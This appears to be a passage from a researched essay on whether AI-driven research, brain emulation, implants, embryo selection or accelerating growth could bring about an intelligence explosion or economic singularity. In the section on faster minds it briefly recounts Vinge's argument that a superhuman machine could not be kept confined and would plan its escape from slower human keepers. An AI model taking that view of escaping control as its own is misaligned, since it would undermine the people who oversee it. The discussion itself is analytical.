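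Taken together, this evidence makes it likely that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic on tasks with clear answers. It is much less certain whether that progress is closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and whether other companies have seen a similar speedup.

### How much faster the researchers must be

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues in three steps that if progress really has doubled, AI must have raised the researchers' own output by much more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

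Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. Growth in training compute has not sped up, so faster progress in algorithms must account for the whole acceleration. If the two used to contribute equally, algorithmic progress must become three times as fast for the overall pace to double. If algorithms used to contribute twice as much as compute, algorithmic progress must become 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

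Second, researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in algorithms, or four to nine times. Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain in labour must keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore estimates a gain in labour of about ten times, with much uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

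A more recent statement from Anthropic affects the first step. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. That total includes training after a model has learned from text, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), though a reply there points out that the largest models may have used more.

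If algorithms account for nearly all progress, they need to improve only about twice as fast for total progress to double, and the gain in labour falls to about fourfold. If AI has also sped up progress by a factor of only 1.6, as METR's 80% guess implies, the gain in labour falls to about 2.6 times (the square of 1.6), close to Kwa's estimate from the amount of code. Cotra's third step would raise the figure again, so a tenfold gain remains possible, but the public numbers don't imply it.

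Kaplan's statement also fits METR's finding that training compute did not drive the acceleration. But people were improving algorithms long before AI could help them much, so the importance of algorithms is not evidence that AI played a large role. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a shortage of it could slow even a very large AI workforce.

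### Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

The strongest predictions concern the third claim. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that automation could compress "years of AI progress" into "months or less". Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that one of the paper's scenarios has a year's worth of advances taking weeks. The reason given is that only thousands of people now work on frontier AI, whereas a developer with expert-level AI could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. These are estimates of what might follow full automation, and nobody has observed such compression. According to the paper, an explosion is far from certain, and the familiar obstacles, from diminishing returns to long training runs, could prevent it.

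Cotra applies similar reasoning to the present, writing that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

METR's main result does not show compounding, because it compares only the average pace before October 2025 with the average pace afterwards. One would expect a single change of pace if AI had given researchers a fixed boost, whereas compounding would make the pace keep rising. Anthropic's estimates did rise between April and August 2026, from "well short" of a doubling to just below one. This hints at compounding, but the company has not published its method and the period is very short. Cotra's point about easy ideas implies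 that even a steady pace would not rule out compounding, because maintaining it may require AI to help more and more.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress, but doubts that the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. He argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger. As an illustration, if each improvement led to further improvements only a tenth to a fifth as large, the whole chain would add up to between 1.11 and 1.25 times the first improvement before dying out.

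Naam also wrote in September that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's report, which came out six weeks later and included unreleased models, makes this claim look wrong, at least for Anthropic. His main argument holds up better, because a weak loop can still give research a substantial boost. Naam admits that he could be mistaken, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that the debate needs better data.

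The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are similarly sceptical in *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?* (2026), because they find that the cost of each unit of progress is rising. Diminishing returns would produce this rise, but it does not settle the question, because costs can rise even when returns to research are above the threshold of 1.

The cost of advancing the frontier is also different from the cost of using what has already been achieved. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year over the past three years. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model cost about $0.30 a question to score 75% on a test of graduate-level science, and by mid-2026 a newer model could match that score for $0.0004 a question. If a lab's costs fell as quickly, the same budget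 would run about 13 times as many AI workers of the same ability each year as the year before. But prices also reflect cheaper chips and competition between sellers, so their fall probably overstates the contribution of better software.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models the acceleration of AI research as sustaining itself only if two conditions both hold. AI has to become able to do a larger share of research tasks, and it has to do each automated task with less computing power. If AI can do only 60% of the tasks, progress is limited by the people doing the rest, even if the AI needs little computing power. AI that can do everything but needs enormous computing power can't run in large enough numbers. Using data on recent progress, Tadepalli finds that capability is probably growing fast enough, but that efficiency growth is so close to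 the required rate that it could fall on either side. With computing power and human labour held constant, acceleration sustained itself in 49% of his simulations.

The 49% depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose for each uncertain quantity, so it isn't a measured probability. The largest source of uncertainty was the rate of efficiency progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that this rate is hard to measure partly because some new methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Suppose a method makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Part of the fourfold gain depends on having more computing power, so AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips could not expect to keep making gains like it. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress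 every few months and that their training runs change little in size between measurements, so the error would be small. He asks them to publish the data needed to check this.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues from AI's sudden success in mathematics that the past record may be a poor guide. He expects superintelligence by 2030, though he also says that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which limits how useful they are at work. The mathematics example is a good reason not to infer from AI's present weaknesses that it will stay weak. It is less helpful on whether the loop of AI improving AI sustains itself, because a model that gets better at proving theorems has not necessarily got better at building models. Mathematicians can also have a computer check a proof line by line, whereas AI researchers often have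 to train a model to find out whether an idea works. Some of the success may carry over, because much of AI research produces numerical results that a computer can check, but the experiments take time and chips.

The coming year should provide a better test. Kwa estimates that computing power for AI is tripling every year, and under Greenblatt's rule of thumb this alone raises the input to research about 1.6-fold a year. A further rise in pace would show that AI is driving the acceleration only if it were larger than the growth in chips can explain. If Cotra's extrapolation is right, Anthropic's progress should soon run well above twice the old pace. A pace that stays near double or falls back would favour Naam. The current index may not record the difference, because Anthropic's models already score close to the maximum on more and more of the index's benchmarks.

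## Other routes to greater-than-human intelligence

If AI turns out to be poor at improving AI, greater-than-human minds could still come from somewhere else. In 1993, Vinge listed four routes: machines, networks that "wake up", close human-computer interfaces and biological improvement of the intellect. Brain emulation, which he did not list, also starts from a human mind.

Any of these routes might produce a cleverer mind once. An intelligence explosion also requires that mind to help make the next one, and the time between generations to be short enough for the gains to build up.

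### Amplifying people instead of building machines

Vinge was thinking mainly of networks and interfaces when he called intelligence amplification "a much easier road" to superhumanity than AI. Evolution has already solved the hardest problems in producing a human mind, so engineers who build on that mind don't have to understand it completely first. He also thought amplification was under way without anyone noticing, because every better way to find or share information adds a little to human intelligence. He wrote in 1993 that somebody with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test.

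Since then, machines have improved much faster than people have. One reason is that the brain, though a working design, is very hard to modify. A programmer can change software and test it the same day, whereas a change inside a living brain requires surgery, a volunteer and months of follow-up.

Another difficulty with amplification is that it gradually turns into AI if only the machine half of a human-computer team improves every year. Vinge suggested letting such teams enter chess tournaments to see whether they could beat either humans or computers alone. For some years the teams did outplay the programs, but chess programs are now so strong that a human partner can add little. Engineers who use AI to write code are also amplified in Vinge's sense, and there too the AI is the part that keeps improving.

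Vinge concluded that amplification might not be clearly safer than AI, though he had hoped it would be, since people would take part in the change themselves. Amplified individuals could become "a rather sinister elite", and millions of years of evolution have left humans inclined to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be more benign. People do have long experience of judging one another's motives, as well as laws and institutions for restraining one another. But those restraints work partly because no individual is far more capable than everybody else, which amplification could change.

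### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge called a human-like mind that simply runs faster "weak superhumanity". He used "strong superhumanity" for a better kind of mind, which he found hard to describe precisely. To illustrate the difference, he imagined a dog whose mind runs much faster than normal, and doubted that even a thousand years of experience would give it any human insight. At a million times normal speed, the dog would live through those years in under nine hours.

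Even weak superhumanity could be dangerous. Vinge introduced the idea while arguing that people could not keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being held prisoner by masters who think a million times more slowly. Each of the masters' days would give the prisoner the equivalent of about 2,700 years to plan an escape.

The dog example is less persuasive when applied to people, who, unlike dogs, can write down what they learn in one century and use it in the next. Much of human history consists of minds of roughly equal capacity building on earlier work. A very fast human mind with a good library might therefore make centuries of progress in days on any problem where thinking was the slow part, although it would still have to wait for experiments. It might also work out how to build a better kind of mind, in which case weak superhumanity would lead to strong. Vinge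 nevertheless thought strong superhumanity was the better basis for guesses about the world after a singularity.

### Networks of people and computers

A network of people can become more capable without its members becoming more intelligent. Vinge proposed software that would let a group work as a "combination organism", for example by keeping it focused on one question and separating members' expertise from their egos. He thought the internet was advancing faster than any other form of intelligence amplification and that people vastly underestimated it.

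This route does contain a feedback loop. Sandberg describes an argument by the systems theorist Francis Heylighen, who emphasises how people influence one another indirectly through what they leave in a shared environment. For example, a programmer who publishes useful code helps strangers, some of whom go on to improve the tools for publishing code. Better communication thus speeds up innovation, including innovation in communication. Heylighen expects this to produce a global superorganism fairly soon.

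One round of this loop can be short, since a new communication tool may spread within months. But the loop may be weak. Billions of people have joined the internet since 1993, yet the world economy now takes longer to double. Larger groups are also harder to coordinate. A team of 10 people contains 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a team of 1,000 contains 499,500. Good worried about a similar problem of organisation inside very large brains.

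It is also unclear what would count as a network waking up. Large engineering firms already solve problems that none of their members could solve alone, so that ability would not be new. If waking up means that the network pursues aims of its own, Vinge supplied no test for it, and nobody else has proposed a good one.

### Brain implants

Direct links between brains and computers have made more measurable progress. Researchers often report an implant's performance in bits per second, a measure of how quickly and accurately the user selects targets on a screen. Correctly picking one square out of 1,024 conveys about 10 bits, so a user who does this once a second reaches about 10 bits per second.

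| Date | User | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Three volunteers in a Stanford study | 1.4 to 3.7 |
| July 2024 | Neuralink's first recipient | 9.51 |
| January 2026 | A later Neuralink recipient, in his first week | Over 10 |
| October 2026 | Neuralink's best result so far | 11.32 |
| For comparison | Able-bodied people using a mouse | 8 to 10 |

The Stanford figures come from Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*, and the 2024 record from ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives the January result and the range for mouse users. The latest record came with better software. According to Antipov's *Рекорд мозга* (2026), Neuralink trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of brain recordings, which helped its decoders cope with signal drift.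 Some users now need about ten minutes of calibration a week instead of ten minutes a day. Antipov warns that laboratories use different tasks and scoring methods, so the rows of the table are only roughly comparable.

Other implants decode speech or typing. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes Casey Harrell, who has the paralysing disease ALS and has used a speech implant at home for two years without researchers present. He has produced two million words at 56 words per minute and works full time. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a user who types 22 words per minute, with errors in 1.6% of words. Ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words per minute.

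For people who can't move or speak, these are very large gains, but they mostly restore abilities that other people already have. Reuters counted 21 participants in Neuralink's trials in January 2026. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* web page lists studies of device control, speech and vision, all for people with severe impairments. A competitor, Paradromics (2026), says it wants to "restore and enhance human capabilities", and reported in September that its first participant could hold real-time conversations.

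Far higher data rates may be possible. Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports a benchmark of over 200 bits per second for the company's device, more than twice the 100 bits per second that Vinge thought would be very useful to stroke victims. But the benchmark measures how much information the hardware can transmit, not how fast a person can decide what to say.

This difference limits how much implants can increase intelligence. Suppose a scientist spends a tenth of the working day typing and clicking. An interface that made those actions instantaneous would raise the scientist's output by only about 11%, because the other nine tenths of the work would take as long as before.

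Vinge was more interested in sending information into the brain. He estimated that a connection to the optic pathway might carry about a million bits per second, though it would require detailed knowledge of the visual system's structure and an enormous web of electrodes. Adding a new pathway to an adult brain would be much harder, so he suggested experiments in which an animal embryo's brain would develop around the electrodes. However, healthy eyes already take in information at a very high rate, and a textbook can still take months to understand.

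So far, implants have improved how users communicate with computers, but not how well they think. Communicating slightly faster doesn't make a user much better at designing the next implant. New decoding software can arrive within months, but new hardware takes years of engineering and clinical trials. If an implant ever makes its user much more intelligent, it will probably be because it connects them to an AI, and further progress will then depend mostly on that AI.

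### Selecting embryos

Vinge wrote little about biological improvement. The most detailed proposal is embryo selection, in which parents undergoing in vitro fertilisation (IVF) choose among several embryos using a genetic prediction of a trait such as intelligence. In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) simulated ten million couples and found that choosing the best of ten embryos raised expected IQ by about 11.5 points compared with choosing at random.

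Shulman and Bostrom assumed that genetic differences between siblings spread the embryos' expected IQs with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best of ten embryos gives an expected gain of about 11.5 points (1.54 × 7.5). This assumes a perfect genetic predictor. With an imperfect one, the gain is multiplied by the correlation between the prediction and the embryo's true genetic value.

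| Number of embryos | Gain with a perfect predictor | Gain with a correlation of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 1.1 points |
| 10 | 11.5 points | 2.9 points |
| 100 | 18.8 points | 4.7 points |
| 1,000 | 24.3 points | 6.1 points |

Choosing from a thousand embryos instead of ten only about doubles the gain, from 11.5 to 24.3 IQ points. The quality of the predictor matters more, and real predictors have been weak. In 2019 a team that included the geneticist Shai Carmi simulated embryos from real people's genomes and found that choosing the best of ten with the predictors then available gained about 2.5 IQ points. Larger genetic studies should improve the predictors, but parents also need enough usable embryos. *Embryo selection*, an online analysis, lists the number of eggs and the yield of IVF as limits alongside predictive power.

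Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over fifty years. Larger effects could accumulate over generations, but slowly. A child selected today would be in their late twenties before contributing to genetics research. In Chalmers's example, a hundredfold gain in intelligence takes 49 generations, each 10% more intelligent than the last. At 30 years per generation, that would take 1,470 years.

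Iterated embryo selection would avoid some of this delay. Scientists would select the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and select again. According to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, several generations of selection would take a fraction of the time a person needs to grow up, and could in theory raise a heritable trait by several standard deviations. For IQ, one standard deviation is 15 points. The main obstacle is making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells.

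Even if this works, it would produce one large jump in intelligence when the children grow up, rather than an intelligence explosion on a laboratory timescale. The same scientists carry out every round with the same predictor, and the more intelligent people who result can't improve the method until they are adults. The predictor may also become unreliable once selection goes far beyond the range of people whose genomes scientists used to build it.

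### An economy of copied workers

Hanson argued in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) that brain emulation could change the world without improving anyone's intelligence. Engineers would scan a particular brain in enough detail to identify every part of every neuron, then combine the scan with models of how each part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. If the scan and the models were accurate enough, the resulting program would behave as that person does. The first emulation might cost billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy perhaps thousands or less.

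Hanson argued that a great improvement in one sector would not be enough to speed up the entire economy. Manufacturing, for example, made up less than a tenth of the US economy, so even extraordinary nanotechnology would have a limited effect. But wages accounted for about two thirds of income in rich countries, and workers are scarce in every sector. Emulations would have roughly the same strengths and weaknesses as people, so once they became slightly cheaper than human workers, they could take over a huge range of tasks almost at once.

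He gave three reasons why growth would then accelerate:

1. A firm could copy a trained worker immediately, without waiting two decades for a child to grow up and finish school. Hanson thought this could easily double or quadruple the growth rate.
2. The cost of computing falls much faster than the economy grows. If most workers are programs, the cost of adding a worker falls at the same rate.
3. A faster-growing economy uses more computers and invests more in developing them, which makes them improve faster still.

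Suppose a copy costs $10,000 including its hardware and earns $20,000 a year above its running costs, and the owner continually spends all of that income on more copies. The workforce then doubles about every four months. If a copy costs $100,000 instead, doubling takes about three and a half years. Both figures assume that earnings per copy hold steady, which requires buildings, energy and machinery to grow as fast as the workforce.

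Hanson expected the economy's doubling time to fall to between a week and a month, an estimate based on his analysis of past growth modes, not on the three reasons. It doesn't match the figures he gives beside it. He starts from a doubling time of 15 years and assumes that growth speeds up 60-fold to 250-fold, which gives a new doubling time of three weeks to three months. The only speed-up he derives from the mechanism itself is two- to fourfold, which would reduce the doubling time to between about four and seven and a half years.

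According to a 2016 Econlib post, monthly doubling is an extraordinary claim and Hanson lacks the extraordinary evidence it needs. This criticism of the number is fair, but the mechanism is more plausible, because it needs only workers that owners can copy cheaply and enough equipment to keep them busy. Hanson was also less certain than the article's opening suggests. In Overcoming Bias he called the printed version a bit too bold, because his last draft said the economy "may" go through such a break, not that he expected it to. A later version of the argument, Angle Journal's *Brain emulation economies* (2015), forecasts such a break sometime in the next century and places most of the new economy in a few dense cities.

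### How far brain emulation has come

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the causes of a brain's behaviour, from a simulation, which may match only the behaviour. A language model trained on somebody's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would contain the memory or report that it had none.

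Researchers have to record a brain's activity, map its wiring and build a working model from both. The wiring maps are progressing fastest.

| Animal | Neurons | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete wiring map; models reproduce specific behaviours |
| Fruit fly | 166,000 | Complete wiring map; models reproduce the activity of known circuits |
| Mouse | 70 million | No complete map; recordings of about a million neurons in the cortex |
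| Human | 86 billion | Complete map not yet possible |

The fruit fly figure comes from *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026), which describes a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord with 125 million connections. It is the largest brain map so far by number of neurons, but a human brain has about half a million times as many.

Zanichelli and colleagues report that the cost of mapping has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the roundworm to roughly $100 for young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. The mouse figure agrees with the low end of a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust. Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the Trust expected imaging a mouse brain to cost $200 million to $300 million, and paying people to correct the automated tracing to cost $7 billion to $21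 billion. AI already does much of the tracing, and if it could also make the corrections, most of that cost would disappear.

Recording neural activity is further behind. No method has captured every electrical pulse from at least 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain, even a worm's. This matters because a wiring map shows which neurons connect but not how strongly they affect one another, and nobody can yet work out those strengths from the map. Computing power is less of an obstacle. Large clusters have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but with simplified neurons and without the data needed to copy a particular person's brain.

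Some companies and universities have ambitious plans all the same. In March 2026 the startup Eon announced that it had put an emulated fruit fly brain into a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that the brain model came from a 2024 paper and that only the link to the body was new. Eon also plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, although imaging one for the Wellcome Trust's map would take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Stanford researchers want to build a "digital twin" of the human brain by training a model on data they will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether this is feasible or useful. A model that only learned to predict such data would be a simulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' sense.

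According to the website of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), faithful emulation of animals with under a million neurons is increasingly plausible, perhaps within the decade. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* suggests that human emulation is a few decades away. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* asks whether emulations could arrive early enough to provide trusted human thinking while people develop superintelligence. On these timescales, arriving that early would require AI progress to slow a great deal. Advanced AI is more likely to make human emulation possible than the other way round.

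### Which routes could feed back on themselves

| Route | What improves | Time for one round | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | Coordination | Months to years | Present but weak |
| Implants | Communication with computers | Months for software, years for hardware | Very little without AI |
| Embryo selection | Inherited ability | 25 to 30 years | Possible but slow |
| Brain emulation | Number and speed of minds | Days for software, months or years for chips | Potentially strong |

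Of these routes, emulation could most plausibly create its own feedback loop, because emulated engineers could design faster computers and then run on them, as in Solomonoff's speed explosion. Manufacturing would limit how fast the loop runs. If engineers running a thousand times faster cut two years of design work to 18 hours, but the factory still needs three months to make the chips, each round takes at least three months.

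That loop produces only weak superhumanity, because the minds get faster but not better. To go further, researchers could alter a copy of an emulation, test it, and keep the change if the copy performed better. They could try thousands of variations in the time one child takes to grow up, though the copies might be people with a claim not to be experimented on. Useful changes might also be hard to find. Hanson favoured emulation because it might work without anyone understanding the mind, but researchers who copied a brain without understanding it would have little idea what to alter.

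The remaining routes are more likely to give limited gains, or gains that accumulate over generations. Such gains could still contribute to an intelligence explosion if the people who benefit work on AI. A 10% rise in the output of every AI researcher would bring the next AI systems somewhat sooner, and those systems could improve much faster than the researchers.

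## Accelerating growth and self-reproducing industry

A break in history might not require a smarter mind. Growth can speed up by itself if what people or ordinary machines produce helps them produce more. That feedback could work through population, technology in general, or factories that build more factories. Population was the first of these for which anyone calculated a date for such a break.

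### The forecast for 13 November 2026

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published their forecast in the journal *Science*. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because its members compete for food and space. The three researchers argued that people may be an exception, since they can communicate and cooperate against nature. A larger population might then cope better with its surroundings and grow faster in percentage terms. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained

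N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. Each doubling therefore takes half the remaining time, and the population becomes infinite in mid-November 2026.

The exact day was a joke. In an interview for Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen pointed out that the date was von Foerster's birthday and that the calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates and, for the day itself, with the figure of roughly 8.3 billion from TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

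| Date | Formula, in billions | Actual population, in billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2023 | 46.9 | 8.1 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | about 8.3 |

The forecast is wrong even allowing for its margin of error. If the population were still five and a half years from becoming infinite and the rest of the formula held, there would now be about 33 billion people.

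Writers disagree about when the formula failed, because the growth rate fell below its prediction long before the total population did. World population growth peaked at just over 2% a year in the late 1960s and has since fallen below 1%, whereas the formula required it to keep rising. But the population had already exceeded the predicted level, so the total stayed above the prediction for another quarter of a century. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026* that it was still above the prediction in 1994.

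*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) repeats the exercise with data up to 2023. It plots 1/N instead of N, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line that reaches zero at the singularity. The plot is nearly straight from about 1800 to 2000, on course to reach zero in 2030, but bends away after that period. Growth before 1700 followed a much slower curve, so the single hyperbola that von Foerster's group assumed does not describe all of the past two millennia.

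Yakovenko's replacement curve peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030. TechSpot's figure is already higher, although part of the difference may come from Yakovenko's use of World Bank data, which run slightly below the UN's. The UN's 2024 projections put the peak in the 2080s, at more than 10 billion.

### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster's group offered only a loose reason why larger populations should grow faster. The economist Michael Kremer supplied a more exact one in 1993, in a paper on population and technology since one million BC. His mechanism has four steps:

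1. Technology determines how many people the land can feed.
2. When technology improves, people have more surviving children, until the extra mouths bring living standards back down to subsistence.
3. Each person has the same small chance of a useful idea, and everybody can use an idea once somebody has had it. Twice as many people therefore improve technology twice as fast.
4. Since population keeps pace with technology, its percentage growth rate is proportional to its size.

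If a population of 100 million grows by 0.05% a year, a population of a billion grows by 0.5%. This is the growth equation with φ = 2, and its solution is the hyperbola that von Foerster's group had fitted.

Kremer also found a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Eurasia and Africa. If more people produce more ideas, larger regions should have advanced further by the time Europeans reconnected them. As the theory predicts, Eurasia and Africa led, followed by the Americas with their cities and farming, then Australia, then Tasmania, where people had one of the simplest toolkits on record. But with so few regions, differences in crops, animals and climate could also explain the order.

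The long record has become weaker evidence too. TechSpot reports that adding UN figures up to 2023 weakens the link between population size and growth rate. The new observations cover a tiny part of history, but they count heavily because they include by far the largest populations.

Step 2 failed. People kept producing new ideas after the 1960s, but those who became richer chose to have fewer children. Kremer allowed for this in a fuller version of his model, in which population growth falls once incomes are high enough. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, argues that von Foerster never expected a literal doomsday and thought society would find a way to regulate its numbers. The 1960 paper called for families of just over two children and discussed taxes and laws to bring this about. Birth rates in most countries fell that far without such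 taxes or laws.

Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes the slowdown as the cancellation of the singularity and suggests that AI could bring it back by turning money into researchers. A richer society can buy more computers, but it does not automatically have more scientists, because it has to raise and train them and only so many people can go into research. If computers can do research, growth would no longer depend on people choosing to have children, because higher output would pay for more computers, and the ideas they produced would raise output again.

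Such machines would only have to match ordinary researchers at a lower price, not be cleverer than people. But new ideas getting harder to find, and research tasks that only people can do, could hold this loop back, just as they could an intelligence explosion.

### Kurzweil's law and Modis's objection

Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", set out in a 2001 essay, holds that each stage of evolution or technology supplies the tools for the next, so progress grows exponentially. He adds that success attracts money and talent, which raises the rate of exponential growth itself. Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-shaped curve and eventually stalls, but he expects another to replace it. His best example is the price of computing, which kept falling as engineers moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

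From this he concluded that the 21st century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. Doubling the pace every decade and counting each decade at its final pace gives roughly that figure: 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. If the pace rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800. Nobody has defined a "year of progress" well enough to check either total.

Kurzweil's other evidence is a chart of milestones, from the origin of life to the personal computer. The gaps between milestones shrink from hundreds of millions of years to decades, and on logarithmic scales the points lie close to a straight line that runs towards the present. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who had compiled one of the lists behind the chart, rejected Kurzweil's reading. He found that an S-shaped curve fits the milestones about as well as an exponential one. The midpoint of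 his curve was around 1990, so major changes should now be arriving more slowly.

The early part of an S-curve looks almost the same as exponential growth, so it can't show whether growth will level off. Suppose a quantity starts at 1, doubles every year at first, and has a ceiling of 1,000. After five years it has reached 31, while a quantity that kept doubling every year would have reached 32. After ten years the figures are 506 and 1,024, and after fifteen they are 970 and 32,768.

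Modis also objected that people choose milestones with hindsight. This is the more damaging criticism, because selective memory alone can produce Kurzweil's line. If a historian lists ten events from the past 10 to 100 years, ten from the past 100 to 1,000, and ten from the past 1,000 to 10,000, the gaps between events will shrink towards the year the list is made, so a list made in 1200 would also show history speeding up.

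The price of computing does not have this problem, because it has a unit and a continuous record. Successive technologies have replaced one another for a century without a break in the trend. But computing is only one product, and the rest of the economy has not followed the same trend.

### Weak links

*Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones as saying that a desktop today has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet US growth stayed at about 2% a year.

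In a 2021 paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of accelerating growth. He reasoned that rapid progress in computing can speed up growth across the whole economy only if information easily substitutes for other goods or inputs. Consumers would have to spend a growing share of their money on information goods as these became cheaper, or firms would have to increasingly replace workers with computing equipment. Either change should show up in the data, for example as faster productivity growth, a rising share of income going to the owners of capital, and a rising share of information equipment in the capital stock. Nordhaus found some slow movement in the shares of capital, but productivity was not accelerating and most of his tests came out negative. He concluded that the singularity was "not near". His data ended before language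 models could do much useful work, so the result does not cover their effect on the economy.

Jones's explanation is that production has weak links, or tasks that other tasks can't replace. This is Thorstad's bottleneck objection applied to the whole economy. In a simple model, output is the harmonic mean of what gets done in many equally important tasks, so doing very badly at any one of them drags down the total. If machines do a share s of the tasks in unlimited quantities and the rest stay as they were, output rises to 1/(1 − s) times its old level.

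| Share of tasks done without limit | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 100% | unlimited |

Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so by this reckoning even an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer. Nearly all the gain comes when machines take over the last few tasks. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth speeds up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

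Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, turned this idea into a model of the US economy. They found that at any given task, machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. Most of the benefit came from moving more tasks to machines. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, the private business sector's efficiency would have grown 87% less between then and 2023.

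Jones and Tonetti's simulations include the loop that Alexander describes, in which automation produces ideas and ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of the past, growth still reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes and incomes become infinite, but not until about 2060. As with von Foerster's curve, the infinity means that the model has stopped applying. Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary. They used ChatGPT's research tool to find out which tasks firms automated in which years, a step they call "heroic".

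The dispute is mainly about how soon the last weak links will be automated. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, notes that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the fastest simulation, but predicts at least 30%, expecting automation to come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume. An economy doubles in less than six years at 13% and in under three at 30%. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, contrasts such hopes with the model's more cautious results, in which output is about 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion may become detectable only after 2100. The model is calibrated on seventy years in which machines never did most research, so we can't use it to predict how quickly they will learn to do it, and the optimists have no measurements of the last few tasks either.

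US productivity growth looks ordinary so far, which counts against predictions that AI would have transformed the economy by now. It is much weaker evidence about the 2030s, because if tasks not yet automated are weak links that limit output, growth stays slow until most tasks are automated and then picks up quickly.

### From molecular assemblers to robot factories

The growth described so far depends on new ideas. An economy could also grow very fast with existing technology if its machines could build more machines without human workers.

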